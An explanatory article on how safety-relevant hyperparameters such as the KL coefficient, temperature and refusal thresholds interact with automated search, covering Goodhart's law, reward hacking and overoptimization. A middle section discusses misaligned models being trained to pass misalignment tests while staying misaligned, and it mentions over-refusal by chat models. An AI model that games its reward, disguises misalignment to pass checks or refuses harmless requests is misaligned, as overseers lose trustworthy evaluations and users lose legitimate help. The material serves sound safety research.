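# Safety-relevant hyperparameters and whether automated search should tune them

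## Which settings affect safety, and how automated search chooses them

A hyperparameter is a setting of a machine learning system that someone fixes from outside the learning process. Parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that the system adjusts as it learns. The standard example of a hyperparameter is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) defines hyperparameters as variables that configure how a learning algorithm behaves. The term can also cover settings that matter only once a trained model is running, such as how much randomness goes into its answers.

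Choosing these values by hand is slow, so engineers often use automated search, a program that tries one complete set of values (a configuration), scores the result, and uses the scores to pick the next configuration or the final one. The practice has a good record. For example, automated tuning helped DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Franceschi and colleagues report that the tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate in games against itself from 50% to 66.5%.

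Most systems that talk to people have no score that fully captures their aim, as counting wins does in Go. Some of their settings affect how safely they behave, but the number that a search uses to rank configurations (the selection score) may not reflect that effect. A search over these settings can make a system safer, but it can also raise the score while safety gets worse.

### Training a language model from human feedback

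Several safety-relevant settings belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common three-step method for turning a language model into a usable assistant.

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. Engineers fit a reward model to these comparisons. This is a second network that gives any answer a number, trained so that preferred answers get higher numbers.
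3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights towards higher scores.

For the second step, most teams use the Bradley-Terry formula, which Nathan Lambert works through in *Q&A 2* of his public course on the method. It gives the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b as 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the reward model's score. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by 2, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time.

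The number r is a proxy reward. It measures what people want imperfectly because it comes from a limited set of comparisons that paid labellers made under controlled conditions. To test how accurate it is, researchers compare it with a more trusted score, the gold reward, which they keep out of training.

If the optimiser pursued r alone, it could drag the model a long way from sensible language. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

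J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt and y an answer. π is the model in training, and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. E[r(x, y)] is the expected proxy reward, the average score of π's answers. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the KL divergence, which measures how far π's output distribution has moved from π₀'s, and the KL coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

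Engineers estimate the divergence by sampling answers from π and averaging log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to each answer. The divergence is zero when the models behave identically. Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that it grows large when the new model puts substantial probability on answers that the reference model would almost never give.

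The objective has an exact solution. The optimal π multiplies each answer's probability under π₀ by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the reward model scores one of them one point higher, the optimal π favours that answer by about 2.7 to 1 with β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 with β = 0.1. The stronger preference is fine if the extra point reflects a better answer. If it reflects a quirk of the reward model, a low β makes the model give the wrongly favoured answer almost every time. Because the formula depends only on the ratio r/β, a β that is high enough for one reward model may be too low for another whose scores are more spread out.

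### Four settings

The KL coefficient is one of four settings that come up again and again in work on tuning and safety.

| Setting | What it does | Who sets it, and when | Safety property it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient (β) | Sets the cost of drifting from the reference model | The training team, before or during training | How far the model can go in exploiting errors in the proxy reward |
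| Exploration rate | Sets how often, or how strongly, a learning agent tries actions that it does not currently rate best | The training team, before training, often with a planned decline | How many harmful actions occur while the agent learns, and which exploits it comes across |
| Temperature (T) | Sets how random word choices are: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) | The provider or the application developer, when the model runs | How reliably the model repeats its usual safe answer |
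| Refusal threshold | Sets the risk score above which a system blocks or declines a request | The provider or the application developer, at deployment | The balance between harmful content let through and harmless requests turned away |

Most RLHF implementations still used the KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert's chapter, but many teams now drop it when a program can check the answers, as with mathematics problems or code with tests. Such a reward leaves less room for exploitation than a learned reward model. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert lists Magistral, DAPO and GLM-5 among the training recipes without the penalty, and DeepSeek-R1 among those that kept it. The training service of Thinking Machines gives a range of 0.01 to 0.1 for the KL coefficient but sets the default to 0.0, so customers train without the penalty unless they change the setting. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that he and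 his colleagues tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the team settled on a coefficient of 0.

Under the simplest exploration rule, "epsilon-greedy", the agent acts at random with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. An agent that never explores may miss good strategies, but one that explores freely in the physical world may break something during training, before anyone has a finished system to evaluate. For language models, the randomness of the sampled answers plays much the same role, since training can only reinforce answers the model has produced.

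Before generating each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a raw score zᵢ for every candidate i, and the softmax formula in the table uses the temperature T to turn these scores into probabilities pᵢ. For example, three candidates with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1. Halving the temperature changes these to 87%, 12% and 2%, while doubling it gives 51%, 31% and 19%. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring candidate, while a higher one makes unlikely continuations more probable, including the opening words of an answer that the model would normally decline to give. Even rare failures matter because people can repeat a request. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, independently on each attempt, the probability that it complies at least once in 200 attempts is about 87%.

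Application developers used to set the temperature routinely, but several providers no longer let them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, for an earlier model in the same line, allows only 1.0 or no value. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message that appears when a request sets the temperature to 0.2, because the model accepts only the default of 1. Anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can still choose the temperature.

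The refusal threshold is applied to a risk score, usually from a separate classifier. Google's *Safety settings* page for its Gemini models describes a typical arrangement, in which the system rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and a developer chooses the level at which blocking starts for each category, such as harassment or dangerous content. These adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. The rating does not measure severity, so a developer who moves the threshold is not choosing how severe content must be to get blocked. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader may well find the second more severe.

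A threshold can also be too strict, causing over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. Over-refusal was conspicuous in 2023, when some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Those refusals came more from training data and deployment instructions than from a single setting.

### How automated search works

Training is an optimisation in which an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to improve a training objective. Automated search adds an outer loop around this inner one. The outer loop proposes a configuration, the inner loop trains a model with it, and the outer loop scores that model and proposes another configuration. In the notation of Franceschi and colleagues, the search optimises f(λ) = M(A(λ)), where λ is the configuration, A the training algorithm and M the measure that produces the score. For a setting such as temperature or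 a refusal threshold, the inner loop only has to run a finished model on test prompts, so each trial takes far less compute.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, note that the search is limited to a range someone has chosen for each setting. They also note that each score is an estimate from limited data, so the leading configuration may be ahead partly by luck. Engineers therefore score configurations on validation data that the inner loop did not train on, and they need a third set of data, which the search has not used either, to judge the winner. A safety measurement kept out of both training and the search is a held-out safety test.

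Grid search is the oldest method. The engineer picks a few values for each setting, and the program tries every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of settings, and four settings with five values each make 625 configurations. Franceschi and colleagues put the time to train one mid-sized image classifier on a single cloud machine at more than two hours, so a grid of that size would take more than 1,250 machine-hours.

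Random search draws each configuration at random from the permitted ranges. It usually beats a grid when there are many settings, because typically only a few of them matter much. *Multi-Task Learning for Argumentation Mining* (2019) reproduces the figure James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio used to illustrate this in 2012. With two settings, only one of them important, a grid of nine trials tests three distinct values of the important setting, while nine random trials test nine. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) notes that random search is also easier to extend, because an engineer can add more trials, whereas a grid needs its resolution fixed in advance.

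Bayesian optimisation, the method used to tune AlphaGo, uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score of each untried configuration and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tries a configuration whose predicted score is promising or very uncertain, and updates the predictions with the result. This usually takes far fewer trials than grid or random search, but the trials have to run largely one after another. All these methods keep a configuration fixed for a whole training run. Population-based training instead changes settings during training, by copying the better runs in a group and altering the copies.

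These procedures all optimise the score regardless of what it measures. Bayesian optimisation improves a flawed score more efficiently than random search does, which is useful only to the extent that the score reflects what developers want.

### When a setting is safety-relevant

Almost any setting can affect safety, so a usable test has to be narrower. We can provisionally call a setting safety-relevant if changing it affects a safety property that the selection score measures badly or not at all.

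When a team tunes the learning rate to minimise loss, the model's average error in predicting held-out text, a rate that is too high raises the loss and the search moves away from it. If the team wants a model that predicts text well, the loss measures the damage that a bad learning rate does.

In the other, a team tunes the refusal threshold to maximise user satisfaction. Users give poor ratings when the system declines their requests and good ones when it complies, even if the request was for help with harassing a former partner. The data leave out the people harmed, such as the former partner, so any loosening of the threshold that pleases more users than it annoys looks like an improvement. This outcome doesn't require a bug, and a better search algorithm would reach it sooner.

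By this test, whether a setting is safety-relevant depends on the score used to tune it. Tuning the refusal threshold is much less worrying if the satisfaction score is combined with a good measure of harmful answers. The learning rate, in turn, can become safety-relevant when the training context changes. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that higher learning rates during fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data were associated with more harmful output. A loss computed on that same data would not show this.

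Telling whether a score measures safety badly requires checking how it is calculated. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a grid over learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, with an unsafe-answer rate for 108 configurations and an over-refusal rate for 60. Using these rates is much better than tuning on loss alone. But the researchers counted refusals by matching phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "unethical". A model that declined in other words would be counted as helpful, so a search that ranked configurations by this count could favour models that refuse in unusual wording over models that refuse less often.

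### Goodhart's law and three separate questions

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, originally argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when officials use it for control. Lambert's *Over Optimization* gives the better-known later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In RLHF, Goodhart's law takes the form of overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't fully match the intended goal. Scoring fresh validation prompts with the same reward model will therefore expose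 overfitting but miss overoptimization. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and the repetition of rare tokens that a reward model overrates. These are cases of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and a flawed proxy can still be worth optimising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews mathematical results in which the outcome depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, particularly how common extreme errors are. Automated search adds a second source of risk because its outer loop also optimises a score. If that score is the proxy reward, the search selects for the same errors that training has already exploited.

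People who debate how to tune safety settings tend to mix up three questions: whether to automate the search, what score the search should optimize, and who sets the permitted range.

Automated search is useful mostly because it can cover many combinations of settings with less computation. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search over 48 combinations of safety instructions and content filters. Optuna, a widely used optimisation program, ran 24 trials with only ten prompts per dataset and found settings about as good as the best from the full grid. The study was small, and testing all 48 combinations was feasible anyway; the saving would matter more in a larger space. Some systems, though, have settings that are unsafe to tune by trial and error. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) describes a method for learning how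 a physical system behaves without driving it into dangerous states. The researchers tune the settings for the final statistical estimate on validation data, but they must fix the settings that govern exploration beforehand, because trying a bad value would itself be unsafe.

Choosing a score is a separate decision from automating the search. Tuning β on the proxy reward alone is the same mistake whether a person or a program does it. *SafeTune* (2026) includes safety in the score. It searches over temperature, four other generation settings and three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), and rates each configuration on the harmfulness and relevance of its answers. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against selecting on reward alone and suggests subtracting penalties from the reward for exceeding a cost budget, for the rate of safety violations and for slow responses.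 The sample code multiplies the violation rate by 5 and the excess cost by 10. Somebody has to set these multipliers too, which means deciding how much reward to give up for fewer violations.

The permitted range gets the least attention, yet it can determine the result of a search. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of a text classifier with a complexity penalty whose strength can vary between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵. If a search minimises the penalised training objective over both the parameters and the penalty's strength, it returns 10⁻⁵ whatever the data, because a weaker penalty always improves the objective. The same holds for β. KL divergence is never negative, so for any given model J(π) rises or stays the same as β shrinks, and a search that ranks values of β by J(π) will choose the lowest one allowed. Ranking by the proxy reward alone does not help, because in the exact solution the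 expected proxy reward never falls as β shrinks, so the person who sets the lower limit still effectively chooses β.

Providers fix ranges of this kind for their customers. Google lets developers switch off the adjustable filters but always blocks what it calls core harms, such as content that endangers children. Researchers who set an AI agent to tune another system must also decide which settings it can change. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that tuned learned controllers for spacecraft. The researchers locked the evaluation procedure, the penalty weight and the safety filter's standoff setting, but in the docking task they allowed the agent to turn the filter itself on or off.

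## Theory: what happens to safety when a search maximises a score

Suppose a team tries 100 configurations of a chat model, and each has a true failure rate of 5% on dangerous prompts. The team doesn't know they are equally safe, so it tests each one on 200 of these prompts and keeps the one with the fewest failures. A typical configuration fails about 10 times, give or take 3. The best of the 100 will typically fail only 3 times, so the team sees a failure rate of 1.5%. On new dangerous prompts, the chosen configuration will fail 5% of the time, like all the others.

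A single configuration has only a 0.9% chance of failing three times or fewer, but the search tests 100 configurations, so at least one may well do so by luck. The best of 10 configurations would typically have a measured failure rate of 3%, and the best of 1,000 about 1%. Longer tests reduce the effect of luck. With 2,000 prompts per configuration, the best of 100 has a measured rate of about 3.8%.

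Economists call this effect the winner's curse. In an auction, each bidder estimates what an item is worth, the highest estimate wins, and it is usually too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to choosing a language model's answers by a proxy reward. The idea applies equally to choosing configurations.

Every configuration in the example was equally safe, so the search did not make the model less safe. But if the team believes the search's score, it may release a model that it would have held back at 5%, or give up some usefulness for a safety gain that doesn't exist. When configurations do differ in safety, a worse one can also score higher than a better one by chance, and benchmark studies have measured how often that happens.

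### How much of an apparent gain is real

If scores are noisy, part of a good score reflects quality and part reflects luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the split. Let X be the true value, Z the measurement error and x the observed score, which is the sum of the two. If X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then

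E[X | score = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The last fraction, the variance of the true values divided by the total variance, is the share of an apparent gain that is real. In the example above, the true values did not vary, so the share was zero.

Now suppose the true failure rates do vary between configurations, with a standard deviation of one percentage point around the average of 5%. A test on 200 prompts adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so on average about 30% of an apparent gain is real. If a configuration scores 2%, three points better than average, we should expect its true failure rate to be about 4.1%, only 0.9 points better than average. With 2,000 prompts, the real share rises to 81%, and we should expect a configuration that scores 2% to have a true rate of about 2.6%.

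Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional Goodhart. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, and they hold that no inexact measure can avoid this. The effect is fairly benign. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with picking basketball players by height alone, and treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the formula, the expected true value always rises with the score, so a longer search yields less than its scores suggest but doesn't make the result worse on average.

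Gao and colleagues saw a worse problem in their experiments, overoptimization, in which the gold reward falls. Noise of this simple kind cannot cause that fall. They attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes a system into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data that trained a reward model, the model may learn to reward length without limit. It will then give higher scores to rambling answers far longer than any in its training data.

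Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways a measure can fail outside ordinary cases. It may rest on a simplified relationship whose errors are small in ordinary cases but grow outside them. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for. Counting refusals by stock phrases can fail in the first way, because the count may be roughly right for a typical configuration but badly wrong for the one a search selects.

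The regressional and extremal effects need different remedies. More test prompts weaken the regressional effect by reducing random noise, but they don't correct a faulty grader, which will misjudge the extra prompts in the same way. The extremal effect is also harder to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A measure can look reliable on every configuration the team has examined and then fail when the search leaves that range.

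### Why the size of rare errors matters

Whether high scores remain informative depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half of a set of answers are worthless (true value 0) and half are good (true value 4), and each answer's score is its true value plus an error. Suppose first that the errors are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 4 is good with a probability of 88%, and one that scores 10 is almost certainly good, because a worthless answer needs an error of 10 to score that high, which is far rarer than the error of 6 that a good answer needs.

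Now let the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink very slowly. An answer that scores 4 has a 94% chance of being good. At a score of 10 this falls to 73%, and at 100 it is 52%, barely better than chance. An error of 100 is almost as common as one of 96, so an enormous score comes from an enormous error and is little evidence of whether the answer is good. Keeping only the highest-scoring answers would therefore give worse results than keeping those that score about 4.

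*Whether or Where?* (2026) turns this into a general condition for independent errors added to the true reward. The expected true reward cannot fall as the score rises if each further unit of error reduces the probability by at least as large a factor as the one before. Normal errors meet this condition, but Cauchy errors do not. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that normal errors produce only a very weak version of Goodhart's law, but that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

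Both results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is rarely true of safety settings such as a refusal threshold tuned on user satisfaction. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If the goal and the error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b, the expected goal still rises with the selected score, by (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) per unit. In this case, which they call benign, the goal keeps improving even though the score becomes less and less informative among the top candidates.

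This result depends heavily on the condition that the goal varies more than the error. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the same expression equals −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point. This happens without heavy tails, because the score mostly measures something else that trades off against the goal. The satisfaction score could easily be like this, in which case a search would make safety worse from its first step, not only at the extremes.

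Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail of the error is somewhat lighter, because of how their example links the error to the goal. The effect of strict selection therefore depends on which configurations have large errors, as well as on how common those errors are.

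### Selecting a model and training one

The searches described so far use the score only to choose between finished candidates. Training instead adjusts the model's parameters in whatever direction raises the score. In March 2025, alignment researchers debated whether this difference matters when the score comes from a test for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

The debate started from a simple case. A team has a list of training ideas, 10% of which would produce an aligned model. It also has a test that correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. For any misaligned model that fails the test, some slight change to its parameters would make it pass while leaving it just as misaligned.

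Suppose the team trains a model with a random idea, discards the model if it fails the test, and starts again with another random idea. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would be misaligned, and 90 of those would pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. Finding one takes between five and six training runs on average, because only 18% of models pass.

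Alternatively, the team can add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training would then probably change each misaligned model just enough to pass. Nearly every model would pass, so passing would no longer be evidence of alignment, and the probability of alignment would return to about 10%. The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% figure is a judgement about what training would do. If the penalty also made some models aligned, the probability would be higher.

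Automated search falls somewhere between training a model to pass a test and drawing configurations independently until one passes. It optimises less strongly than training because it doesn't compute how to change the parameters in order to pass. But most methods use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually keep the highest-scoring configuration instead of stopping at the first acceptable one.

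Suppose we extend the example so that when a model fails the test, the search keeps the training idea and changes a minor setting, such as the order of the data. Assume this change doesn't affect whether the model is aligned but gives the test a fresh chance to be wrong. If the search allows three attempts per idea, 27% of misaligned ideas eventually pass, and a passing model has a 29% chance of being aligned. With ten attempts, 65% of misaligned ideas pass and the chance falls to about 15%, which is closer to the result of training against the test, even though the search never trains on it.

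Random search avoids this problem, and its effect is also limited. Choosing the best of n independent draws can raise the probability of any kind of outcome by at most a factor of n. If one configuration in 10,000 is unsafe in a way the test doesn't detect, a random search over 100 configurations will select one at most 1% of the time. For draws that are answers from a model, Gao and colleagues use an exact formula for the KL divergence this choice produces, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.6 for the best of 100 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the model that the last one produced. The limit also doesn't apply to a search that builds on its earlier winners.

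One of several objections to the argument for discarding failures is that training ideas are not independent. They come from the same research community and often rest on the same assumptions, so perhaps most of them work or almost none do. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt then has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if one model fails and the next passes, the chance is only 10%, because the failure was evidence against all the ideas. A team that keeps going until something passes will always end up with a passing model, even if none of its ideas work. Configurations of a single training recipe are more alike than separate research ideas, so this objection applies even more strongly to hyperparameter search.

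The numbers may also be much less favourable. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones, discarding the models that fail raises the probability that a remaining model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. Requiring models to pass five such tests would raise it to about 24% if the tests' errors are independent, which is hard to establish.

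A reply to the original argument disputes that a team should always keep its test out of training. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test tends to reduce this multiplier, but it may raise the odds before the test. Suppose it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but left the test unable to distinguish them from misaligned ones. Then 60% of passing models would be aligned, compared with 50% if the team had used the test only to discard models that failed.

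That might happen if the test steers a model early in training, before it can fool anyone and while its tendencies are still forming. At that stage, even a test that a finished model can easily defeat might still train the model well. A team that can afford only one large training run also has more reason to use whatever knowledge it has during training, because it can't discard failures. The reply also recommends using good tests on cheap trial runs to learn which ideas are bad, instead of drawing repeatedly from the same list.

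The disagreement is mostly about how much training on a test improves the model and how much it spoils the test, and nobody has measured either well. The case for keeping some tests out of both training and search is stronger, because without such a test a team can't tell whether a better score means fewer misaligned models or better disguised ones. Even a held-out test is of limited use if it makes the same errors as the test the team optimised. Researchers could check for shared errors by training against one misalignment detector and measuring how much worse the others become at catching the behaviour that remains.

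### Why a search on proxy reward lowers β

We can predict what happens when a search tunes the KL coefficient β on the wrong score, because the RLHF objective has an exact solution. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. We can derive the effect of β on the expected proxy reward in four steps.

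1. Write t for 1/β. The rescaling factor is Z(t) = E₀[exp(t·r)], an average over the reference model's answers.
2. The derivative of log Z with respect to t is E₀[r · exp(t·r)] / Z. This is the expected proxy reward of the optimal model, E[r].
3. Differentiating once more gives Var(r), the variance of the proxy reward across the optimal model's answers.
4. Since t = 1/β, its derivative with respect to β is −1/β². The chain rule gives dE[r]/dβ = −Var(r)/β².

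Variance is never negative, so as long as some answers score better than others, a search that ranks values of β by proxy reward will pick the smallest value allowed.

The same calculation gives −Cov(g, r)/β² as the derivative of the gold reward g, where Cov(g, r) is the covariance of gold and proxy reward across the current model's answers. As β falls, the gold reward rises while this covariance is positive, stops rising when it reaches zero, and falls once it turns negative.

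Suppose a reference model gives three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers make up 89% of its output and earn a proxy reward and a gold reward of 0 each. Good answers make up 10% and earn 1 on both. The remaining 1% are exploits, such as confident nonsense, which earn a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of −1. The optimal model then behaves as follows.

| β | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward | Share of exploits |
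|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 1.80 | −0.67 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | Almost 100% |

The gold reward peaks at about 0.17 near β = 0.8. This peak can't be identified from the proxy column, and a search that maximises the proxy reward would select β = 0.1.

Real training may not reach the optimum that the formula describes, and a very low β can make a run collapse, which lowers the proxy reward too. A search would therefore avoid values that cause collapse and choose the lowest β at which training still works, which gives no protection against answers that the reward model overrates.

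Finding a better value requires some gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues developed a method for this, HedgeTune, which applies to systems that generate several answers and use a proxy reward to choose one. It tunes either the number of answers or how strongly the choice favours the highest-scoring ones. HedgeTune uses a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores to search for the point at which increasing the setting further no longer raises the gold reward. In one simulation, the researchers made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidate answers, favouring high-scoring answers to the right degree gave about 10% more gold reward than always choosing the top-scoring one.

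They also present a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, the expected gold reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. This would make the search easier, but the theorem is stated for any bounded gold reward, which is too general. Suppose that the gold reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 60th percentiles of proxy score and between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 everywhere else. Taking the best of 2 answers then gives an expected gold reward of 0.12, the best of 10 gives 0.05 and the best of 100 gives 0.24. It is safe to assume at most one turn if the gold reward itself rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. Otherwise a search that stops at the first peak may miss a better one, so a team should check a wide range of settings.

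### When no value of β is enough

The calculation above assumes that the rescaling factor Z is finite. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, Z is infinite for every β, so no optimal model exists. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what can happen in that case.

They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In their central theorem, they prove that if the reference model's reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

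The proof builds such a model by picking a very high reward level t and raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t, while leaving the rest of the behaviour almost unchanged. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because rewards above t now occur with probability c/t. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. As t grows, c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm rises, so the divergence shrinks too.

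For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and the goal is to raise the average reward by at least 10. With t = 1,000, the new model can do this by giving answers with rewards above t 1% of the time, for a KL divergence of about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, one such answer in 100,000 is enough, and the divergence is about 0.0003. If the reward were normally distributed, raising its average by 10 standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 50.

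If the true value of answers is light-tailed, a model that stays very close to the reference model can't be much better than it, so any huge proxy reward it earns must come almost entirely from errors in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for unlimited proxy reward with no real improvement. Raising β does not rule this out, because the penalty is β times a divergence that can be arbitrarily small. A search over β therefore can't fix the problem, even if it uses the gold reward to choose.

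The result applies to language models under the mild assumptions that adding a token to a text has a predictable effect and that the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't require the errors to be independent of true value. But it only shows that bad models with excellent scores exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together under the usual penalty, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or adjusts β automatically to keep it near a target. Once the reward is large, such training may increase the reward more by making rare exploits more extreme than by keeping ordinary answers good.

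They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the optimal model grows without limit as β approaches zero. Under those conditions, it would be right for a search to drive β to its minimum.

Independence is hard to replace with a weaker condition. Requiring only that errors average zero at every level of true value is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values follow a standard normal distribution and the reward model is exactly right except on mediocre answers (true values between −1 and 1), where its errors are normal with mean zero and variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors, so the average true value of the chosen answers levels off as selection becomes stricter.

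To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also used an attack algorithm to search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and the chat model would almost never have produced it. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, so an optimiser would gain very little reward for a large divergence.

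This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for those two models. It is weaker evidence about other models, and the attack covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It also doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimization with reward models of the same general kind. Kwa and colleagues suspect the reason is dependence, meaning that the answers a reward model overrates most may also be worse than average. If so, a low β can be unsafe even when the tails are light.

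The proposed remedy is a reward that is bounded or at least light-tailed. With a bounded reward, β also limits how much more likely any answer can become. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the optimal model can make an answer at most exp(2/β) times as likely as it was before optimisation. A rare exploit can therefore become at most about 7 times as common at β = 1, 55 times at β = 0.5 and 485 million times at β = 0.1. The bound offers almost no protection at β = 0.1, so a bounded reward still needs a sensible lower limit on β.

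Bounding the average reward across all answers, rather than the reward for each one, doesn't solve the problem, because a few extreme answers can still push the average close to its ceiling with almost no KL divergence. Bounding can also distort the goal. Profits from trading shares really are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to care whether a loss was large or ruinous. The distortion may matter little when the score is only a proxy for something else. Researchers have long clipped score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1 when training agents, for example.

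### How the damage grows as β shrinks

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for the difference in gold reward between a model aligned to the gold reward and one aligned to the proxy, both optimal for the same β. Its key term is exp(N/β), where N is the amount by which the proxy overrates an answer. If N is 0.5, this term is 1.6 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.25 and 148 at β = 0.1.

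In the example with three kinds of answer, a model aligned to the gold reward would earn 0.23 at β = 1, compared with 0.16 for the model aligned to the proxy. At β = 0.5 the figures are 0.45 and 0.09, and at β = 0.25 they are 0.86 and −0.67. The gap grows from 0.07 to 0.36 to 1.53, but it can't exceed 2 here because every answer is worth between −1 and 1. The weight that the proxy-aligned model gives to overrated answers grows exponentially, while the gap levels off once exploits dominate its answers.

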